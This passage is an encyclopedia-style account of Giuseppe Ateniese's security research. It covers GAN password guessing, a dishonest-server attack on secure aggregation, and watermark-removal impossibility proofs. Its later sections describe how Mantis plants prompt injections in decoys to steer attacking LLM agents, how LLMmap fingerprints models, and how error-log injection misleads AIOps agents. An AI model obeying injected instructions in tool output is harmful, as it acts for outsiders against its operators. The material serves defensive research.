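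Later in 2017 the same three researchers, with Paolo Gasti of the New York Institute of Technology, used a GAN to guess passwords. Websites normally store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. An attacker who steals the hashes can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. Tools such as HashCat and John the Ripper generate guesses by applying handwritten rules to known passwords, such as adding digits or replacing letters with numbers. In *PassGAN*, Hitaj and Ateniese (2017) instead trained a GAN on leaked passwords to learn their patterns without handwritten rules.

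The training data came from RockYou, a gaming company that had lost about 32 million passwords. The researchers trained on 80% of those with ten characters or fewer, and tested on nearly two million others that had not appeared in the training data. After 50 billion guesses, about seven billion of them different, PassGAN had found 34.2% of the test passwords. It also found 21.9% of a set leaked from LinkedIn. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which fixed a fault that had greatly reduced the number of different guesses.)

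The table gives the results on RockYou. FLA is an earlier neural network that predicts a password one character at a time, and the Markov model predicts each character from the few before it.

| Tool | Different guesses | Passwords found | Different guesses PassGAN needed to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| John the Ripper | 1 billion | 23.3% | 1.4 billion |
| Markov model | 0.49 billion | 26.9% | 2.5 billion |
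| HashCat (Best64 rules) | 0.36 billion | 31.8% | 5.1 billion |
| FLA | 0.75 billion | 33.0% | 6 billion |

PassGAN eventually beat every tool, but it needed about 14 times as many guesses as HashCat and eight times as many as FLA. In the paper's best-known result, adding PassGAN's output to HashCat's found 51% more RockYou passwords and 73% more LinkedIn passwords than HashCat alone. This took roughly 20 times as many guesses as HashCat had made. Hitaj and Ateniese argued that the number of guesses matters little, because attackers can prepare them in advance and storage is cheap. That argument is reasonable when each guess is quick to check, but much less so when a website uses a deliberately slow hash.

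The press mostly left out the number of guesses. Ateniese collected headlines on his web page, such as "Artificial Intelligence, Slayer Of Passwords" from a sensor industry magazine. *Science* reported that guessing passwords had become "a whole lot easier", and the security site Dark Reading listed PassGAN among its coolest hacks of 2017.

Later comparisons were less favorable to PassGAN. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (2022) described its training as inherently unstable, which can lower its accuracy. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools, reported that the language model PassGPT recovered 41.9% of a test set, compared with 23.3% for the best GANs.

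The most thorough test came from researchers at Sapienza, including Mancini, a co-author of the 2013 paper. In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) rebuilt six password-guessing models and ran them under the same conditions. After 500 million guesses on RockYou, PassGAN had found 12.4% of the passwords, an improved GAN 19.7%, PassGPT 48.9% and FLA 60.5%. PassGAN also gained the least from extra guesses.

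This result undermines the claim that PassGAN was competitive with FLA, at least for an attacker with a limited number of guesses. It doesn't contradict the original measurements, which gave PassGAN 6.7% after 100 million guesses and 15.1% after a billion, on a somewhat different test set. The new test also stopped far short of 50 billion guesses. Corrias and colleagues confirmed one of the original paper's conclusions, that different tools find different passwords and work best in combination.

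### Secure aggregation and the dishonest server

Google developed secure aggregation to prevent servers from inspecting individual updates. The protocol lets the server see only the total. Suppose Alice's update is 5, Bob's is 8, and they share the secret number 100. Alice adds the secret and sends 105, while Bob subtracts it and sends −92. The server adds these to get 13, the correct total, without learning either update. In the real protocol, each update is a long list of numbers, many users share secrets in pairs, and the total is still correct if some users drop out.

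In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), Dario Pasquini, Danilo Francati and Ateniese showed that a dishonest server can get around secure aggregation. The paper was formally published in 2022, when Pasquini was at EPFL in Lausanne, Francati at Aarhus University and Ateniese at George Mason. This time the attacker runs the server, which sees only the totals but chooses the model that each user receives.

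The security proofs for secure aggregation assume that a dishonest server can't influence what honest users add to the total, but in federated learning it can, because users compute their updates from the model the server sends them. The server can send different models to different users in the same round so that the total reveals one chosen person's update. The masking still works as designed, so neither a better masking protocol nor more users would help.

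The researchers also showed that the server could test whether a chosen picture was in one user's data. On three collections of images, the test was right about 99% of the time when the user trained on up to 128 pictures at once, and at least 96% of the time in the hardest setting. It never missed a picture that was there, and its false alarms, which were caused by similar pictures, can also be informative. Users could easily notice the attack that exposes a full update, but they probably wouldn't notice the picture test because it changes so little.

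The main remedy is to ensure that everyone has received the same model. Users can sign and exchange fingerprints of their models, which requires an extra round of messages. A neater solution, which needs no extra round, computes each mask from both the shared secret and the model received. If Alice and Bob have different models, her mask might be 100 and his 37, so the server would get a useless total of 76 instead of 13. Both remedies require a trusted way to learn other users' public keys, and neither stops a server from sending the same harmful model to everyone. Pasquini and colleagues left open the case of systems in which users train on different versions of the model by design.

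### Federated learning privacy in 2025 and 2026

The attack is still part of the standard list of threats. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a broad survey, also recommends checking that all users have received identical models. *Hear No Evil* (2025), however, proposes software that runs statistical tests on a model before the user trains it, and concludes that with such detection malicious servers pose no serious threat to practical systems.

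Comparing models catches a server that sends users different models, even if nobody can tell what is wrong with them, while statistical tests may also catch a harmful model sent to everyone. The tests are reliable only if users run them and new attacks resemble known ones, so comparing models is the safer defence against the attack by Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese.

*Emerging Paradigms for Securing Federated Learning Systems* (2025) points out that secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation, can still require too many messages when there are many users. These methods also don't prevent anyone from drawing inferences from the final result. Differential privacy can limit those inferences, but adding enough noise to protect people may make the model much less accurate.

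*FPLIER* (2026), a method for analysing biological data held in several places, shows how developers deal with this. It describes secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, as complementary to differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from the combined results. However, it uses only secure aggregation and relies on experiments to find settings that appear safe enough. That choice is understandable, but it provides no formal guarantee about what the finished model reveals. Even with both protections, a group of hospitals could still reveal how common a disease is among their patients, because differential privacy does little against property inference.

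## Work on generative AI at George Mason University

Ateniese's earlier machine learning papers are mostly about what a model reveals about its training data. At George Mason he has also studied what models produce and do. Two papers examine whether a watermark can reliably identify AI output. Others are about ways to mislead LLM agents, which are large language models connected to tools so that they can plan and carry out actions in steps.

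### Watermarks in the Sand

A watermark in this sense is a hidden statistical signal in a model's output that the holder of a key can detect. One well-known scheme for text, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, marks a different part of the vocabulary as "green" at each position and makes the model slightly favour green words. If half the words are green at each position, an unwatermarked 200-word text will contain about 100 of them, give or take 7. A text with 140 is almost certainly watermarked.

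Someone who wants to pass off such a text as their own can try to edit out the signal. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, Zhang, Edelman, Francati, Venturi, Ateniese and Boaz Barak of Harvard examined whether any watermark could withstand this. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive particular kinds of change, such as edits to a limited number of words.

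The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original. The researchers argued that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one, and that the attacker could even use the watermarked model as the judge.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

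The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which scheme produced the watermark. They also don't have to preserve the text's meaning. A student with a watermarked essay, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade, which leaves far more freedom than rewording the first one.

The watermark disappears because the attack is a random walk among the good answers to a prompt. The attacker starts with the watermarked answer and repeatedly makes small random changes, each leading to another good answer. Like shuffling a pack of cards, this gradually destroys all trace of the starting position. The changes don't depend on the key, so after enough of them the answer is practically independent of the key too, just like one written by a person who has never seen it. A usable detector must almost never flag such answers, because innocent people would otherwise be accused,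 so it will almost never flag the attacker's answer either.

If the detector wrongly flags a fraction f of unmarked answers, the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − f)/2, or 45% when f is 10%. The rate is halved because the theorem requires the second assumption to hold only for answers of roughly median quality or better. If the assumption also holds for poorer answers, the success rate approaches 1 − f. The number of attempted changes grows in proportion to T/p, where p is the chance that a change preserves quality and T is the number of steps before the walk's position is nearly independent of its starting point. The theorem puts no limit on T, so the attack is practical only if T is small enough for real text.

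The second assumption does not hold for some prompts. For example, when a mathematical problem has one correct answer in a fixed format, there is nothing for the attacker to change, but there is also no room for the model to add a watermark.

The researchers tested the attack on three watermarking schemes for text and two for images. In the table, the p-value is the chance that unmarked content would look at least as watermarked as the content tested. Content with a p-value above 0.05, a common cut-off, counts as unmarked. GPT-4 compared the quality of the original and altered versions on a scale from −1 (the original is much better) to +1 (the altered version is much better).

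| Scheme | Content | p-value before | p-value after | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | Text | 0.002 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | Text | below 0.000000001 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| EXP | Text | below 0.0002 | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| Stable Signature | Images | 0.000006 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Invisible Watermark | Images | 0.00002 | 0.21 | −0.14 |

The attack pushed all five watermarks below the level of detection on average, with little loss of quality. It used a weaker model to change text written by the open model Llama 2. When the weaker model wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the Llama 2 version every time, so the attacker was not simply replacing the text with equally good writing from another source. The quality scores for text are averages over successful attacks, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed.

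Zhang and colleagues expected progress in AI to help attackers more than defenders, because better models are better at assessing quality. They still saw uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making casual cheating less convenient. For disinformation, they thought verifying where something came from often matters more than detecting whether AI made it.

### Experimental objections

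Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, disputed both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). They first tested whether a random walk removes all trace of its starting point. They took two answers to the same prompt, changed one up to 1,000 times, and had a language model pick which answer the result came from. If no trace remained, the model would have been right about half the time. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly resolved the rest.

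They also doubted that small changes can turn any good answer into any other without producing bad ones along the way. A writer who turned *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one phrase at a time would have to pass through a muddled mixture of the two, which a strict judge of quality would reject.

To test the other assumption, the researchers had people compare 795 altered texts with the originals, then measured how well automatic judges agreed with these people. The best judge scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. Its errors add up over an attack with hundreds of steps. Full attacks on three watermarking schemes removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average. That estimate fell to 10.5% after human reviewers rejected the texts that had become worse.

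Those averages cover 21 combinations of watermark and editing method, including some in which the editing never worked, and a real attacker would choose a method that does. Against a scheme called SIR, changing one sentence at a time removed the watermark in 75% of cases, or about 49% after human review, which is too often for the watermark to stop a determined cheat. The human review was small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts per combination.

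The test of origins sets a stricter standard than an attacker has to meet. An essay can lose its watermark and still keep the topic and argument that reveal where it came from. This evidently happened in these experiments, since about a quarter of the attacks succeeded even though every tested text remained traceable.

The results therefore don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when its assumptions hold, but they show that removal was much less reliable in practice than the word "impossibility" suggests. Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

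*Disappearing Ink* (2025) raised a separate objection to the proof, concerning computer code. To judge a program's quality, an attacker would have to check whether it does what the prompt required, and no method can do this for every program. That rules out a perfect judge, but an attacker may only need to test one program. The paper also found that disguising code defeats a common family of code watermarks, so those watermarks are vulnerable even if the objection holds.

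### A numerical limit on robustness

Francati, Venturi and Ateniese returned to the subject with Shubham Vivek Pawar and Yevin Nikhel Goonatilake in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025). They calculated how much of a hidden signal an attacker can change before detection becomes impossible. Their new result doesn't depend on judging quality or on random walks.

They treated the watermark as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size q. The detector needs to be sound, meaning that it almost never flags unmarked content, and robust, meaning that it still recognises a marked string after someone has changed part of it. They proved that no detector can be both once an attacker can change more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. This limit is one half for bits, where q is 2, and three quarters for an alphabet of four symbols.

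In the proof, the attacker replaces every symbol with one chosen uniformly at random. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so the attacker changes about 1 − 1/q of the string. The result is a random string that contains no information about the original. No detector can be both robust and sound against this attack. To be robust, it would have to recognise the string as an altered watermark, but to be sound, it would have to treat the string as unmarked, because anyone could have produced it without a watermark.

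Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much. A detector that wrongly flags half of all random strings will still miss about half of the marked strings after this attack.

A simple construction shows that the limit can't be any lower. The secret key is a random string that also serves as the watermark. The detector counts the positions where a candidate differs from the key, and accepts it if the number is safely below the limit. With 1,000 bits, it could accept up to 400 differences. An unrelated string would differ in about 500 places, give or take 16, so it would almost never pass. This wouldn't work as a real watermark, since the output would always be the same, but it proves that detection is possible at any rate of change below the limit.

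The result confirms that an earlier design by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn was already as robust as possible to independent bit changes. Their pseudorandom codes hide a signal that looks random to anyone without the key, and they tolerate such changes to just under half the bits.

The impossibility proof only needs an attacker who changes each symbol independently, which makes it stronger, because an attacker who can coordinate changes is at least as powerful. But it also makes the limit a poor guide to how well a watermark survives ordinary editing, where changes come in groups and words are deleted. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that no known binary pseudorandom code withstands large fractions of both deliberate substitutions and random deletions.

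The limit is also very loose for large alphabets. If each symbol were a word from a vocabulary of 50,000, an attacker would have to change more than 99.99% of the words in the text, and the theorem does not guarantee that the result would still be any good.

In images, a large change to the hidden signal can be almost invisible. In more than a thousand trials on a recent watermark, one routine edit flipped about half the hidden bits and made the decoder fail every time, while the pictures looked practically the same.

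### Watermarking in law and practice

Lawmakers have required AI companies to label their output, but have not required strong watermarks. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to output, using methods that are robust "as far as this is technically feasible". Under the Act as adopted, this requirement starts in August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators postponed to August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but does not cover text. China has required labels in the metadata of AI-generated files since September 2025, and also encourages watermarks.

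Among the companies, Google has gone furthest with its SynthID system, which watermarks text, images, audio and video. A weak watermark can help with all of these aims because most people who share AI content don't try to hide its origin. The impossibility results matter more for exams, fraud and propaganda, where someone has a reason to remove the watermark.

### Mantis

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used prompt injection, a weakness of language models, as a defence. In prompt injection, text placed in a model's input makes it follow someone else's instructions. An LLM agent attacking a computer has to read the computer's replies to decide what to do next, so the defender can put instructions in those replies.

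Their open-source system, Mantis, surrounds a computer's real services with decoys, such as a file server that lets anyone log in or a web page with an obvious security flaw. It inserts instructions only after an agent has broken into a decoy. By then the visitor has shown hostile intent, and the researchers found that an agent was also easier to steer once it seemed to be making progress. Mantis hides the instructions from human visitors, but the agent still receives them in the reply.

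The defender can choose between two responses. The "tarpit" sends the agent into an endless set of fake folders with tempting names. Each folder can list thousands of others, which makes the agent's model process more text and raises the attacker's costs. A person would soon realise that something was wrong, but the agents in the tests kept exploring. The "counterstrike" gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's own machine.

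The researchers tested Mantis on three practice computers with easily exploited security flaws, which made defence hard because an attacker could break in quickly. They used three publicly available attack agents, running mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with further tests on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent and the computer. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3%, and the defender achieved the chosen response in about 95.4%. Mantis mostly failed when an agent made mistakes in attacking the decoy and moved on to a real service.

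These figures are for models from 2024. Newer models may well be harder to fool, but they are probably not immune. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists prompt injection among the problems developers are still working on. Attackers can also adapt without a better model by telling the agent to avoid known decoys, filtering out Mantis's standard phrases, running the agent on an isolated machine or having a person supervise it. Pasquini and colleagues argued that supervision would still be a partial victory for defenders, because it makes attacks slower and more expensive.

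The counterstrike poses a serious legal problem because US law generally prohibits breaking into someone else's computer, even in response to an attack. The attacker may also be using a computer hijacked from an innocent person. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged the legal and ethical difficulties and kept their experiments to isolated systems. The Stack's *"Mantis Framework" counter-attacks hackers' AI agents* recommended talking to a lawyer before using it. For most organisations the tarpit is the better option, since it wastes the attacker's time without entering their computer.

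### LLMmap and "AI Oops"

The same three researchers presented LLMmap at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The tool identifies the language model behind an application by sending a few carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eight questions were enough to distinguish 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. Pasquini and colleagues suggested that Mantis could use LLMmap to tailor its instructions to the attacker's model, but an attacker could also use it to tailor attacks to the model behind a company's chatbot.

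*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), which they wrote with several other researchers, is about agents that maintain a company's computer systems. These agents read error logs to diagnose faults and then fix them. An outsider can insert text into the logs by sending requests that cause errors. If the text gives a believable but false explanation of the fault, the agent may make a harmful change while trying to fix it. The researchers also built a filter that removes untrusted text from the logs before the agent reads them. In their tests, it reliably blocked the attacks and didn't interfere with the agent's normal work.

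### Public statements on AI

Ateniese has said fairly little in public about AI outside his research. He gave a talk on AI and privacy in 2020, while he was at Stevens. In 2021, the year George Mason hired him, he said society was adopting AI "probably too fast".

His most specific comment was about Mantis. In *AI About-Face*, a 2024 Dark Reading article, the journalist Robert Lemos quoted him as saying that the system exploits something "very hard to patch". Ateniese said the only solution for now was to have a person supervise the model, but then asked, "what is the purpose of the LLM in the first place?" That is a good argument against fully automated attacks but a weaker one against supervised attacks, because an agent that needs occasional help can still save an attacker a lot of work. He does not appear to have publicly stated a view on AI alignment, extinction risk or regulation.
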